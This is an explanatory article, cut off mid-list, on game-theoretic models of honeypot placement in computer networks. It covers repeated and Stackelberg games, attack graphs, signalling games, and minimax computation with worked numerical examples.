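# Repeated games between attackers and defenders: honeypot placement, equilibrium and robustness to changing threats

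## What is a repeated attacker-defender game?

A repeated attacker-defender game is a mathematical model of a contest in which the same attacker and defender meet again and again. The defender has more to protect than it can cover, and the attacker chooses where to strike. The idea is about as old as the use of game theory in military planning. In *Local Defense of Targets of Equal Value*, written for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Belzer, Dresher and Helmer-Hirschberg (1949) worked out optimal attack and defence strategies when each side knows the other's capacities but not its choice. Much of the recent work concerns computer networks.

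A network owner has several servers and one honeypot, a monitored decoy machine or service with no legitimate use, so any contact with it is suspicious. The honeypot draws intruders away from real machines and records what they do. But a believable honeypot requires hardware, software and an administrator's time, as Durkota, Lisý and colleagues (2016) point out in *Case Studies of Network Defense with Attack Graph Games*, so the owner cannot put one in front of everything. Each day the owner decides where to put the honeypot, and an intruder, who cannot see where it is, decides which server to try. The best place for the honeypot depends on where the intruder will go, and the intruder's best target depends on where the honeypot is. For this reason, Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies*, treat honeypot placement as a game rather than an ordinary budgeting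 problem.

### One round as a table

A simplified network has two servers, a database worth 3 to the attacker and a mail server worth 1. In this game, the defender puts the honeypot on one server and the attacker tries one, each choosing before seeing the other's choice. If the attacker tries the server with the honeypot, they set off an alert and get nothing; otherwise, they get the server's full worth.

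| Attacker's gain | Attacker tries the database | Attacker tries the mail server |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypot on the database | 0 | 1 |
| Honeypot on the mail server | 3 | 0 |

This is a normal-form game, meaning that both sides choose simultaneously and their pair of choices fixes both payoffs. It is also zero-sum, so the attacker gains whatever the defender loses and each cell needs only one number. The example comes from Williams's *The Compleat Strategyst* (1954), an early popular primer on game theory, where the targets are two military installations. Williams counts the value that survives, out of a total of 4, while the table above counts what the defender loses, but the strategies are the same either way.

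A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff against a given strategy of the other player. In this table, the best responses form a cycle. When the honeypot is on the database, the attacker prefers to target the mail server. The defender then prefers to move the honeypot to the mail server, which makes the database the better target, so the defender moves the honeypot back to the database.

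The way out is to randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, from which a player draws one action each round (a single action played for certain is a pure strategy). Let x be the probability that the honeypot is on the database, also called the database's coverage. The attacker's expected gain is then

- 3(1 − x) from trying the database,
- x from trying the mail server.

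The attacker will choose the server with the larger expected gain, so the defender wants to make that gain as small as possible. As x rises, the gain from the database, 3(1 − x), falls and the gain from the mail server, x, grows, so the larger gain is smallest when the two are equal. Setting 3(1 − x) = x gives x = 3/4, and the attacker then expects a gain of 3/4 from either server.

We can find the attacker's best strategy in the same way. Let y be the probability that the attacker tries the database. The attacker expects 1 − y if the honeypot is on the database and 3y if it is on the mail server. The smaller of these payoffs is largest when they are equal, which happens at y = 1/4, where both are 3/4. The attacker should therefore try the less valuable mail server three times in four, since the honeypot is usually on the database.

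The two calculations show that the defender can hold the attacker to 3/4 a round whatever the attacker does, and that the attacker can secure 3/4 whatever the defender does. This number is the value of the game, V. The two mixed strategies form a Nash equilibrium, which means that each is a best response to the other. Nash (1950) proved in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one such equilibrium if the players can randomise. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs, so the game has a single value. In other games, Nash notes, two equilibria can give different payoffs. Larger tables need more algebra, but the logic is the same.

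When both sides play their equilibrium strategies, the attacker loots the mail server on 9 days in 16, hits the honeypot on 6, and gets the database on 1, for an average payoff of (9 × 1 + 1 × 3)/16 = 3/4 per day. For a company that would not survive the loss of its database, the average understates how much that one day in 16 matters. Williams acknowledges that calculating with averages assumes a player who can survive the bad days. If the defender can't, the payoffs need correcting, and the corrected game will probably no longer be zero-sum.

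### Why a fixed placement does worse

Suppose the owner doesn't want to randomize and always leaves the honeypot on the database, the obvious place for it. An attacker who works this out takes the mail server every day and gains 100 over 100 days. Under the equilibrium mixture, the attacker's expected gain over the same period is 75. If the owner always leaves the honeypot on the mail server instead, an attacker who works that out gains 300.

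Randomising helps the defender only if the odds are right. If the defender places the honeypot by tossing a fair coin each morning, the attacker can expect to gain 1.5 a day from the database, or 150 over the 100 days, which is worse for the defender than never moving the honeypot.

The defender must keep today's placement secret from the attacker. But Williams points out that the attacker may know every past placement, and even the odds of each placement, and still gain nothing. This is possible if the defender picks the placement by a random draw, which leaves no habit for the attacker to detect.

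A defender who plays the equilibrium mixture can miss the chance to exploit a weak attacker. An intruder who tries the database every day still averages 3/4 against that mixture, while a defender who noticed the pattern could leave the honeypot on the database and lose nothing. Williams calls game theory "a conservative theory" because it does not rely on the enemy's stupidity. The question of whether a defender can exploit a weak attacker without becoming vulnerable to a strong one arises only when they meet more than once.

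### The same round, many times

In a repeated game, the table above describes the stage game, the single round that the players repeat. Players can remember earlier rounds, so their choices can depend on the history, which is the record of what has happened so far. *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) defines a strategy as a rule that assigns a mixed action (a set of odds over the available actions) to every possible history.

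Each day in the two-server game can end in four ways, so after ten days there are 4¹⁰ possible histories, a little over a million, and a full strategy must specify a response to each one. Researchers usually study simpler strategies. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which the defender covers one of K targets each round and both sides use memory-one strategies, where the odds of each choice depend only on what the two players did in the previous round. With two servers, such a strategy has four sets of odds, one for each way the previous round could have ended. The simplest strategy ignores history and uses the same odds every day.

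Using history can make a defence worse. Suppose an owner moves the honeypot each morning to whichever server the attacker hit the day before. An attacker who spots the rule alternates between the two servers, always hitting the one just left open, and collects 3, 1, 3, 1 and so on. That averages 2 a day, twice the loss from a honeypot that never moves. *Strategic Attack & Defense in Security Diffusion Games* (2018) simulates a similar rule, in which a defender shifts resources after each round towards the parts of a network that the attacker has just captured. For the defences that had worked best in the first round, the shift increased the number of nodes captured in later rounds because it left other nodes weaker.

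To compare strategies over a whole contest, one has to turn a stream of daily payoffs into a single number, and this depends on the horizon, meaning how many rounds there are. Write g_t for the payoff in round t. Renault sets out two standard choices. Over a fixed horizon of n rounds, one takes the plain average:

(1/n) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_n).

With no fixed end, one can discount, giving later rounds less weight:

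λ × [g₁ + (1 − λ)g₂ + (1 − λ)²g₃ + …], with λ between 0 and 1.

The λ in front makes the weights add up to one, so the result is on the same scale as a single day's payoff. With λ = 0.1, losing the database on the first day contributes 0.3 to the total, while losing it on day twenty contributes about 0.04. One can also read λ as the chance that each round is the last. A patient player has a λ close to zero, so next month counts nearly as much as today. Cheng and colleagues use the extreme case of patience, the long-run average over infinitely many rounds.

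Repeated games also differ in what each side sees between rounds. In Renault's basic model, both players learn both actions after each stage. Network owners rarely see this much. A honeypot detects contact with itself, but a quiet theft from the mail server may leave no trace for months. *Two Can Play That Game* (2018), a study of how analysts inspect security alerts, uses a model in which the attacker observes the whole past and the defender never observes the attacker's action. The two sides then have different histories, and each can base its actions only on its own. The owner who chases yesterday's attack, for example, could not follow that rule without knowing where the attack was. What the defender learns after a round is called feedback, and results about learning defenders depend heavily on how much of it they get.

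### Markov games and leader-follower games

Two other models often appear beside repeated games, sometimes in the same paper.

In a repeated game, the players face the same payoff table every day. A Markov game, also called a stochastic game, has a set of states, each with its own table, and the current state and the players' actions determine the probability of each possible next state. A repeated game is a Markov game with only one state. Suppose that once the attacker has stolen a database, there is nothing left there to protect, and the defender can leave the honeypot on the mail server permanently. The players then have to consider which state today's choices could lead to, as well as today's payoff. Sayed and colleagues describe a military network in which machines come and go. When a machine leaves, some routes to the valuable servers disappear, and the defender faces a new table with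 a new equilibrium. In their model, the probability that a machine leaves depends on how well connected it is, and neither player influences that probability.

In a leader-follower game, or Stackelberg game, the leader acts first, and the follower observes and then picks a best response. According to the survey by Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017), *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy*, security models often cast the defender as leader, on the assumption that attackers watch a defence before they act. If the intruder can see where the honeypot is today, the owner loses at least 1 every day. If the intruder can see only the odds, the owner who plays the database with probability 3/4 still loses just 3/4 on average, because at those odds neither server is a better target than the other. In this literature, a Stackelberg equilibrium normally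 means that the defender commits to a mixed strategy and the attacker best-responds after seeing the odds but not the day's placement.

The number of rounds and the order of moves are separate features of a game, so a model can have both repeated rounds and a defender who moves first. In Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, the defender announces a rule for reacting to the previous round, and the attacker studies the rule and then plays against it forever.

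### What the model takes for granted

The tidy answer of 3/4 rests on assumptions, and the two-server table is small enough to show what happens when they fail.

Both sides know the payoffs. *Security Games with Decision and Observation Errors* (2010) states explicitly that players who know the payoff tables can compute the equilibria and play one. Suppose the defender believes the database is worth 3, but it is actually worth 5 to both sides. The defender then chooses coverage of 3/4, and the attacker can expect to gain 5/4 by attacking the database. With the correct coverage of 5/6, the defender's expected loss would have been 5/6. Attackers may well be better informed about the payoffs than defenders. The attacker in the model from *Honeypot Allocation for Cyber Deception in Dynamic Tactical Networks* (2023), for example, has information about the network's layout from reconnaissance before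 the game begins.

The attacker is rational only in the sense that they choose a best response. In a zero-sum game the defender's guarantee does not depend on this, since the cap of 3/4 holds however the attacker plays. But the prediction that attackers will favour the mail server does depend on it, as do guarantees in games that are not zero-sum, where an attacker's mistake can hurt both sides. There is some reason to doubt that people in general play optimally. When Durkota and colleagues asked 45 people, including employees of security companies, to place honeypots in a simple network, only 15 percent chose something close to the optimal defence.

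The table stays the same, which may be a reasonable assumption over a week. Over a year, though, the owner will add servers and move data between them, so odds computed for the old network will gradually become inaccurate even if neither side makes a mistake.

The final assumption is that the defender faces the same attacker each time. *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) drops this assumption and models several attackers in one network. In the two-server example, suppose there is also a spy who wants correspondence and values the mail server at 3 and the database at 1, with the defender again losing whatever the attacker gains. The earlier defence, which protects the database with probability 3/4, loses 9/4 a day against the spy, three times as much as against the thief. If the thief and the spy are equally likely to attack each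 day and the defender cannot tell which it will be, no choice of probabilities brings the average daily loss below 3/2. A defender who knew each day which one to expect could limit it to 3/4.

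## How is honeypot placement written as a game?

The two-server table already listed the payoffs, but to write a real network as a game, a modeller has to decide what the defender can do with a honeypot, what each outcome is worth, and what the attacker knows before choosing. These decisions vary quite a lot between published models.

### Choosing what a decoy looks like

A honeypot is often an extra machine on the network, and its owner can choose what it imitates. Píbil, Lisý and colleagues (2012), in *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks*, built the honeypot selection game around that choice. Every server has an importance value, so a customer database might be a 4 and an old desktop machine a 1. A round goes like this:

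1. Chance draws the values of n real servers from a distribution that both sides know.
2. The defender sees the draw and adds k honeypots, choosing an apparent value for each.
3. The attacker scans the network, sees all n + k values in no meaningful order, and attacks one machine.

An attacker who hits a real server gains its value, and the defender loses the same amount. Hitting a honeypot earns the attacker nothing. The attacker knows how many honeypots there are, but not which machines they are.

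Suppose the real servers are worth 4 and 3, and the defender disguises one honeypot as a server worth 5. A naive attacker chooses the honeypot. A more careful one may decide that it is "too good to be true" and attack the server worth 4 instead, so the highest-value disguise isn't always the best one.

The smallest version of the game shows how much more an attacker gains when the disguise is predictable. There is one real server, equally likely to have a value of 1 or 2, and one honeypot. If the defender always makes the honeypot look like a 2, an attacker who sees a 1 and a 2 knows that the 1 is real, and gains 1. An attacker who sees two 2s has to guess, and also gains 1 on average. If the defender instead copies the real server's value, the attacker always has to guess, and gains 1/2 or 1 depending on the draw, for an average of 3/4. No other strategy does better for the defender. Without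 a honeypot, the attacker would average 3/2.

The attacker can guarantee a certain gain by choosing at random from some set S of machines. At worst, the k most valuable-looking machines in S are all honeypots, so the expected gain is at least

(sum of the values in S − the k largest values in S) / (number of machines in S).

For the scan showing 5, 4 and 3, the attacker can guarantee (12 − 5)/3 = 7/3 by choosing among all three. Píbil and colleagues use this bound to discard poor disguises. With one honeypot and real servers worth 4 and 3, the real servers' values alone guarantee the attacker 3/2. Disguising the honeypot as a server worth 1 would therefore waste it, because no sensible attacker would attack it.

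In computed examples of networks with five real servers, valued from 1 to 4, honeypots after the first brought almost no benefit when the defender always imitated the most valuable kind of server. Under the optimal strategy, the attacker's gain kept falling as the defender added honeypots.

In an extension, the attacker may first probe a few machines. Each probe returns "real" or "honeypot" but is sometimes wrong, and the attacker updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. If two machines look identical and a probe is right 80 percent of the time, an attacker who trusts it hits the real server 80 percent of the time instead of 50. *Game-theoretic Foundations for the Strategic Use of Honeypots in Network Security* (Kiekintveld, Lisy and Pibil, 2015) presents both versions and a third in which the attacker must work through the network in several steps.

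### Placing honeypots along an attack path

An intruder often has to break into other machines before reaching the database. An attack graph shows the possible routes. Its nodes are hosts, and an edge from one host to another means that an attacker who controls the first can exploit a weakness in the second. In the game from *Honeypot Allocation for Cyber Deception in Dynamic Tactical Networks*, the attacker picks a path from an entry node to a target, and the defender places up to H honeypots on edges. Both sides know the graph and the value v(i) of every host i. The attacker doesn't know where the honeypots are and must attack.

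The game is zero-sum. The defender's payoff is a sum over the hosts that the attacker enters, plus two cost terms:

R = Σ [Cap × v(i) if the edge into host i has a honeypot, or −Esc × v(i) if it doesn't] − C_d × (number of honeypots) + C_a × (number of steps in the path).

Cap and Esc are weights for a capture and an escape, C_d is the cost of one honeypot, and C_a is the attacker's cost per step. Each step has a cost because a longer path gives the attacker more chances to be noticed.

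For example, suppose a network has one entry point and two routes to a database worth 100. One route goes through a web server worth 20 and the other through a laptop worth 10. The parameters are Cap = Esc = 1, C_d = 5 and C_a = 1, and the defender can place at most one honeypot.

| Defender's payoff | Attack via the web server | Attack via the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| No honeypot | −118 | −108 |
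| Entry → web server | −83 | −113 |
| Web server → database | 77 | −113 |
| Entry → laptop | −123 | −93 |
| Laptop → database | −123 | 87 |

The 77 in the third row is the sum of −20 for losing the web server, +100 for catching the attacker on the way into the database, −5 for placing the honeypot and +2 for making the attacker take two steps.

The honeypots next to the database do at least as well as the ones near the entry against either attack. This leaves two options worth considering. Neither is best against both routes, so the defender has to randomise between them, as in the two-server game.

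The −83 in the second row includes the loss of the database's full value, even though the attacker has already hit a honeypot on the way into the web server, because a capture doesn't end the attack in this formula. In Durkota and colleagues' model, the first contact with a honeypot raises an alert and the defender stops the attack. Under that rule the −83 would become 16, since the defender would gain 20 for the capture, lose 5 for the honeypot and gain 1 for the attacker's single step. A modeller who expects somebody to respond to alerts quickly should probably not use the formula unchanged.

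### How quickly the table grows

The table above has five rows because there are four edges and at most one honeypot. With m edges and up to H honeypots, the number of rows is

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, H),

where C(m, h) is the number of ways to choose h edges out of m. For a fixed H this grows on the order of m^H, as Sayed and colleagues note.

| Honeypots allowed | 10 edges | 50 edges | 100 edges |
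|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 51 | 101 |
| 2 | 56 | 1,276 | 5,051 |
| 3 | 176 | 20,876 | 166,751 |
| 5 | 638 | 2,369,936 | 79,375,496 |

With five honeypots, doubling the number of edges from 50 to 100 multiplies the number of placements by about 33, close to 2⁵.

The number of attack paths can grow even faster. If a network has ten layers of three hosts and every host connects to all three in the next layer, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths through 30 machines. The examples in the literature are much smaller. The 20-node network in the 2023 attack-graph study has ten edges worth considering and four attack paths, so the payoff matrix has 40 cells if the defender places exactly one honeypot.

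The defender can avoid some of this growth. The payoff is a sum over edges, so the defender's expected payoff against a path depends only on each edge's coverage. A defender with 100 edges can therefore describe a strategy with 100 probabilities instead of 79 million. This would not work if the first capture ended the attack, because the expected payoff would then also depend on which honeypots appear together.

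### Deciding how many decoys to run

In the games so far, the number of honeypots is either given or capped. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*, ask what share of a network's hosts should be honeypots when the attacker can't tell which hosts are real. They use a signalling game, in which one player knows something and the other sees only a signal of it. Here the signal is whether a host looks busy or quiet. A real host's workload determines how busy it looks, so a fixed share γ of real hosts look busy. The defender chooses how the honeypots look, and the attacker sees the signal and decides whether to attack.

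In their numerical example, an attack changes the defender's payoff as follows:

| | Honeypot | Real host |
|---|---|---|
| Looks busy | +100 | −40 |
| Looks quiet | +10 | −20 |

The attacker receives the opposite amount, minus 10 for the effort of attacking. The defender loses 5 for maintaining each honeypot, and another 80 for each one that has to look busy.

Suppose there are 100 real hosts and half of them look busy. The attacker gains 40 − 10 = 30 from attacking a busy real host and loses 110 from attacking a busy honeypot. Attacking all 50 busy real hosts would gain 1,500, so attacks on busy hosts break even when there are about 13.6 busy honeypots. The attacker gains 10 from a quiet real host and loses 20 from a quiet honeypot, so attacks on quiet hosts break even with another 25 honeypots. The two thresholds are 13.6 and 38.6 honeypots per 100 real hosts, or 12 and 28 percent of all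 hosts, including honeypots.

In general, let A be the attacker's net gain from a busy real host divided by the net loss from a busy honeypot, and let B be the same ratio for quiet hosts. The thresholds are

- p₁ = Aγ / (1 + Aγ),
- p₂ = (Aγ + B(1 − γ)) / (1 + Aγ + B(1 − γ)).

Below p₁, all the honeypots look busy and the attacker attacks everything. Between p₁ and p₂, the attacker attacks every quiet host but only 90 percent of busy ones. Above p₂, the attacker leaves quiet hosts alone and attacks busy ones 80 percent of the time. At that rate, the defender earns an average of 0.8 × 100 = 80 from a busy-looking honeypot, which equals the extra cost of making it look busy.

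Below p₂, an extra honeypot covers its maintenance cost because attackers keep hitting it, but above p₂ the defender loses that cost on average. The best ratio must therefore be at one of the two thresholds. With γ = 0.5, the defender loses 30 per real host with no honeypots, about 28 at the lower threshold and about 18 just above the upper one.

Xu and colleagues report that the lower threshold becomes the better choice once γ passes 0.79, but their payoffs don't support this. At γ = 0.85, the defender loses 33.5 per real host with the lower threshold and 28.7 with the upper one. The upper threshold is better for any payoffs that satisfy the paper's assumptions, because the defender's payoff at each threshold is linear in γ and is higher for the upper threshold at both γ = 0 and γ = 1.

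The other main result concerns fictitious play, a learning rule in which each side best-responds to how often the other has chosen each action. The attacker can't see which busy hosts were honeypots, but knows γ and p, the share of hosts that are honeypots. If a fraction P of all signals so far were busy, the attacker estimates that honeypots look busy with probability γ + (P − γ)/p.

The proof of convergence represents the game as a small table. A honeypot can look busy or quiet, and the attacker can attack every host, only busy hosts, only quiet hosts or none. An earlier theorem shows that fictitious play approaches equilibrium in any table with two actions on one side, as long as the table is non-degenerate, meaning that no strategy mixing k actions leaves the opponent with more than k best replies. Ties that violate this condition can occur when p is exactly at a threshold, so the defender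 moves p slightly to one side. The theorem also excludes one value of γ, which is 0.25 with the payoffs above.

In a simulation of 100,000 rounds with γ = 0.5, the attacker's frequencies settled near 80 percent for busy hosts and zero for quiet ones after about 10,000 rounds. The result assumes that both players follow the learning rule, so it gives the defender no guarantee against an attacker who learns differently or deliberately misleads the defender.

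### Where the payoffs come from

A network owner can measure some of the inputs these models need. Durkota and colleagues collect data with network scanners and feed it to MulVAL, a program that builds the attack graph. They suggest estimating each exploit's cost and success rate from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard way of rating security flaws. The owner probably also knows roughly what a honeypot costs to run.

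The value of a host is much harder to determine. In their case study of a television company's network, Durkota and colleagues assume that the studio computer is worth 1,000 to both sides, that the attacker loses 200 if detected, and that a honeypot mimicking the studio computer costs 130. The attack-graph study draws the values of intermediate hosts at random between 10 and 50. Xu and colleagues pick numbers that satisfy a list of inequalities, such as the condition that an attack on a busy honeypot reveals more than an attack on a quiet one. Values chosen in these ways are enough for testing an algorithm, but not for deciding where a company should put its honeypots.

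Only relative values matter in the simplest games. Multiplying every payoff in the two-server table by 1,000 leaves the best strategies unchanged, so the owner needs to know that the database is worth three times as much as the mail server, but not what either is worth in dollars. Once the payoffs include the price of a honeypot, the owner has to measure hardware bills and stolen records on the same scale. The attacker's penalty for being caught is probably the hardest number to estimate, since it depends on who the attacker is and what they stand to lose.

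### When is zero-sum a fair assumption?

Because the game is zero-sum, the attacker in the attack-graph formula earns C_d whenever the defender buys a honeypot. This is harmless, though strange if taken literally, because the attacker can't affect how many honeypots the defender buys, so that term never changes which path is best. Similarly, the defender can't affect the number of steps in the attacker's chosen path. Removing each player's costs from the other player's payoff makes the game non-zero-sum, but every best response, and so every Nash equilibrium, stays the same.

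The same argument applies to *A Non-Zero-Sum Game Model for Optimal Cyber Defense Strategies* (Park and Dagher, 2025), which presents its model as an alternative to zero-sum games. The attacker's payoff is the value of a host times the chance that the exploit works, minus the exploit's cost. An attacker who meets a honeypot just loses that cost. The defender starts with the total value of the network, pays for the honeypot, and loses whatever the attacker takes. For any given attack, the two payoffs add up to the same total wherever the defender places the honeypot, so the equilibrium strategies are those of a zero-sum game.

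Intelligence is a more serious problem for the assumption. What a defender learns by watching an intruder in a honeypot may be worth far more than the intruder loses from the failed attack. Suppose that in the two-server game each capture is worth 1 to the defender, while the attacker still gets 0. The attacker's payoffs haven't changed, so covering the database with probability 3/4 still leaves them indifferent between the servers. But the defender now breaks even on average when the attacker tries the database (3/4 × 1 − 1/4 × 3 = 0) and loses 1/2 when the attacker tries the mail server. In the new equilibrium, the attacker tries the database one day in three instead of one in four, and the defender's average loss falls from 3/4 to 1/3. The defender still places the honeypot with the same probabilities, but now has a reason to encourage attacks on the database.

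*Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, also by Park and Dagher, uses payoffs with this kind of asymmetry. A defender who catches an attacker gains the value of the host minus the cost of the honeypot, while the attacker loses only the cost of the exploits. The defender places honeypots on hosts instead of edges, and a host is worth more the closer it is to a target. If value halves with each step from a target database worth 100, a machine two steps away is worth 25.

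Each attacker in this model has their own target and set of exploits, and so their own attack graph. The defender starts with a probability for each attacker type, commits to a mixed strategy first, and revises the probabilities after each observed move. If a thief and a spy seem equally likely, and thieves use a certain exploit four times as often as spies do, seeing that exploit raises the probability of a thief from 50 to 80 percent. One zero-sum table can't represent both attackers if they have different goals. In the paper's simulations, successful attacks fell to zero within a few rounds, and the method could handle networks of 500 hosts.

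Píbil and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's gain isn't always the defender's loss, but they chose a zero-sum game because it is faster to solve and its solution limits the defender's loss against any opponent. That limit holds even if the table is wrong about the attacker's motives, as long as it gives the defender's losses correctly. However, a defender who relies on it may use honeypots to guard machines that no actual attacker wants.

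## How is the equilibrium of one round found, and what does it advise?

The limit on the defender's loss comes from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. For example, a network might have a database worth 10 to the attacker, a file server worth 8, a mail server worth 5 and a test server worth 2. The defender has one honeypot, the attacker tries one server, and an attacker who hits the honeypot gets nothing. If one player has to make a fixed choice and the other finds out what it is, the player who chooses second has a big advantage. When the defender chooses first, the honeypot should go on the database, and the attacker then takes the file server and gains 8. When the attacker chooses first, the defender puts the honeypot on the chosen target and the attacker gains 0.

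The minimax theorem states that this advantage disappears when both sides can randomise. In any zero-sum table with finitely many rows and columns,

min over x of [max over y of g(x, y)] = max over y of [min over x of g(x, y)] = V,

where x is the defender's mixed strategy, y is the attacker's, and g(x, y) is the attacker's expected gain. On the left, the defender chooses odds and the attacker replies knowing those odds. On the right, the attacker chooses odds and the defender replies. In the four-server network both sides of the equation equal 4.71.

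### Writing the problem as a linear program

The theorem guarantees that V exists but doesn't provide a way to calculate it. The usual method is linear programming, which minimises or maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. Let p_i be the probability of placement i, and let g(i, j) be the attacker's gain from attack j against that placement. The defender's program is to make V as small as possible, subject to

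- p₁g(1, j) + p₂g(2, j) + … + p_m g(m, j) ≤ V for every attack j,
- p₁ + p₂ + … + p_m = 1,
- p_i ≥ 0 for every placement i.

The first line is a separate constraint for each attack, requiring that it gain no more than V on average. V is also an unknown, and at its minimum at least one attack gains exactly V. The other two lines make the p_i valid probabilities. They sum to one because the defender uses exactly one placement each round (leaving the honeypot switched off can count as a placement), and none can be negative.

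The attacker's program is the mirror image of the defender's. It finds the odds that guarantee the attacker the largest average gain, V, against every placement. The two programs are duals, so they always have the same optimal value, and this gives one proof of the minimax theorem. Solving the defender's program also gives the attacker's odds, because the dual variables attached to the attack constraints are the attacker's mixed strategy, as Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues (2011) note in *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs*.

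Linear programs are easy to solve by the standards of game theory. Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method showed that they can be solved in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the table and the number of digits in the payoffs. Huiberts reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that OpenAI settled the remaining theoretical question in November 2026 with an algorithm whose number of arithmetic steps doesn't depend on the number of digits. This is unlikely to matter to a network owner, because estimates of what a mail server is worth don't have many digits.

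### A formula for one attack on separate targets

In the four-server network the owner doesn't even need a linear program. Suppose there are n targets with values v₁, v₂, …, v_n, the defender has k honeypots, and the attacker makes one attack, which gains v_i at an unprotected target i and 0 at a honeypot. If x_i is target i's coverage, the attacker can expect to gain v_i(1 − x_i) there. To hold this to V or less, the defender needs

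x_i ≥ 1 − V/v_i.

If v_i is less than V, the right-hand side is negative and the target needs no coverage. Giving a target more than the minimum does nothing to lower the attacker's gain elsewhere, so the cheapest way to enforce V is

x_i = max(0, 1 − V/v_i).

A lower V requires more total coverage, so the best V the defender can achieve is the one at which the x_i add up to k.

Kiekintveld, Jain and colleagues (2009), in *Computing optimal randomized resource allocations for massive security games*, find this point by starting with the most valuable target and working down the list. Their algorithm is called ORIGAMI, and on the four servers it goes like this:

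1. Reducing the attacker's expected gain at the database from 10 to 8 takes coverage of 1 − 8/10 = 0.2.
2. Reducing the gain at the database and the file server to 5 takes 0.5 and 0.375, or 0.875 in total.
3. Reducing the gain at the database, file server and mail server to 2 would take 0.8 + 0.75 + 0.6 = 2.15, which is more than one honeypot can provide.

The owner can therefore afford to get below 5 but not down to 2, and will spread the honeypot over three servers. When m targets have some coverage, adding up the formula for x_i gives

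V = (m − k) / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/v_m).

Here that is (3 − 1)/(1/10 + 1/8 + 1/5) = 2/0.425 = 4.71.

| Server | Value | Coverage | Attacker's expected gain | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 10 | 0.529 | 4.71 | 0.235 |
| File server | 8 | 0.412 | 4.71 | 0.294 |
| Mail server | 5 | 0.059 | 4.71 | 0.471 |
| Test server | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The database is worth twice as much as the mail server but gets nine times the coverage. The test server gets none, because an attacker can expect 4.71 elsewhere and only a guaranteed 2 there. The owner could add ten more test servers without changing the best placement of the honeypot.

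The formula also gives the value of adding honeypots. V falls to 2.35 with two honeypots, 1.08 with three and zero with four. The first honeypot therefore saves 5.29 a round, the second 2.35, the third 1.27 and the fourth 1.08. If each one costs 2 a round to run, measured on the same scale as the losses, the owner should run two.

Kiekintveld and colleagues' version of the formula includes a loss c for an attacker who is caught, so the required coverage becomes (v_i − V)/(v_i + c). In the four-server network with one honeypot and c = 2, V falls to 4.13 if the defender gains what the attacker loses. The mail server's coverage doubles to about 0.12, because the threat of capture makes a small amount of coverage there deter the attacker more.

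### Why the mail server attracts most attacks

In equilibrium the attacker tries the mail server on nearly half of all days, although it is the least valuable of the three defended servers. As in the two-server game, the defender's odds give the attacker the same expected payoff from each defended server. The attacker's odds have to make the defender equally willing to put the honeypot on any of the three.

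Putting the honeypot on server i saves the defender y_i × v_i on average, where y_i is the probability that the attacker tries that server. For the saving to be the same on every server, y_i must be proportional to 1/v_i. Scaling 1/10, 1/8 and 1/5 to add up to one gives 0.235, 0.294 and 0.471. An attacker who tried the database more often than this would give the defender a reason to leave the honeypot there.

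Suppose the owner sees from a year of logs that the mail server gets the most attacks, and moves the honeypot there permanently. Against an attacker who keeps to the equilibrium odds, the average loss stays at 4.71, although the honeypot now catches the intruder 47 percent of the time instead of 27 percent. An attacker who notices the move can attack the database every day and gain 10 each time. The number of intruders caught is therefore a poor measure of how well the honeypot is working.

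### How much worse are other defences?

The exploitability of a defence is the attacker's expected gain from a best response to it, minus V. It can be computed for any strategy and is zero for an equilibrium strategy.

| Defence | Odds for database / file / mail / test | Attacker's best gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the database | 1 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 8 | 3.29 |
| Equal odds | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 7.5 | 2.79 |
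| Odds proportional to value | 0.4 / 0.32 / 0.2 / 0.08 | 6 | 1.29 |
| Rounded equilibrium | 0.5 / 0.4 / 0.1 / 0 | 5 | 0.29 |
| Equilibrium | 0.529 / 0.412 / 0.059 / 0 | 4.71 | 0 |

Equal odds are only slightly better than a fixed placement. Odds proportional to value put the honeypot on the mail or test server more than a quarter of the time and leave the database exposed on six days in ten. With the rounded version of the equilibrium, the owner loses only 0.29 more than with the exact one. An owner can therefore get close to the optimal result by drawing one of ten slips of paper each morning, with five for the database, four for the file server and one for the mail server.

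Calculating exploitability this way requires V, which may be hard to compute, but exploitability can be bounded without it. Any attacker strategy y guarantees the attacker some minimum gain, and V can't be lower than that. The attacker's best gain against x, minus the gain that y guarantees, is therefore an upper limit on the exploitability of x. This limit holds for odds from any source, whether a linear program, a learning rule or a language model.

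Durkota and colleagues used the same kind of test in their survey of 45 people, having an attacker best-respond to each person's defence. Defences close to the game-theoretic solution lost 236 on average. About a quarter of the respondents defended each possible network separately, without using the attacker's uncertainty about which network they faced, and lost 267. The weakest group always arranged the honeypots so the attacker saw the same network, and lost 343.

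### Storing coverage instead of placements

Kiekintveld and colleagues wanted to schedule air marshals on flights, where there are too many possible placements to list. With 100 targets and 10 identical resources, there are 1.7 × 10¹³ placements. As with honeypots on edges, the defender can instead store 100 coverage probabilities, as long as the payoffs depend only on which target is attacked and whether it is covered.

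This raises the question of whether the defender can actually carry out a given list of coverages. Kiekintveld and colleagues prove that it is always possible when any resource can go to any target. As long as no coverage exceeds one and they add up to the number of resources, some mixture of whole placements produces exactly those probabilities. With two honeypots in the four-server network, the formula gives 13/17 for the database, 12/17 for the file server and 9/17 for the mail server. The owner gets these by protecting

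- the database and file server with probability 8/17,
- the database and mail server with probability 5/17,
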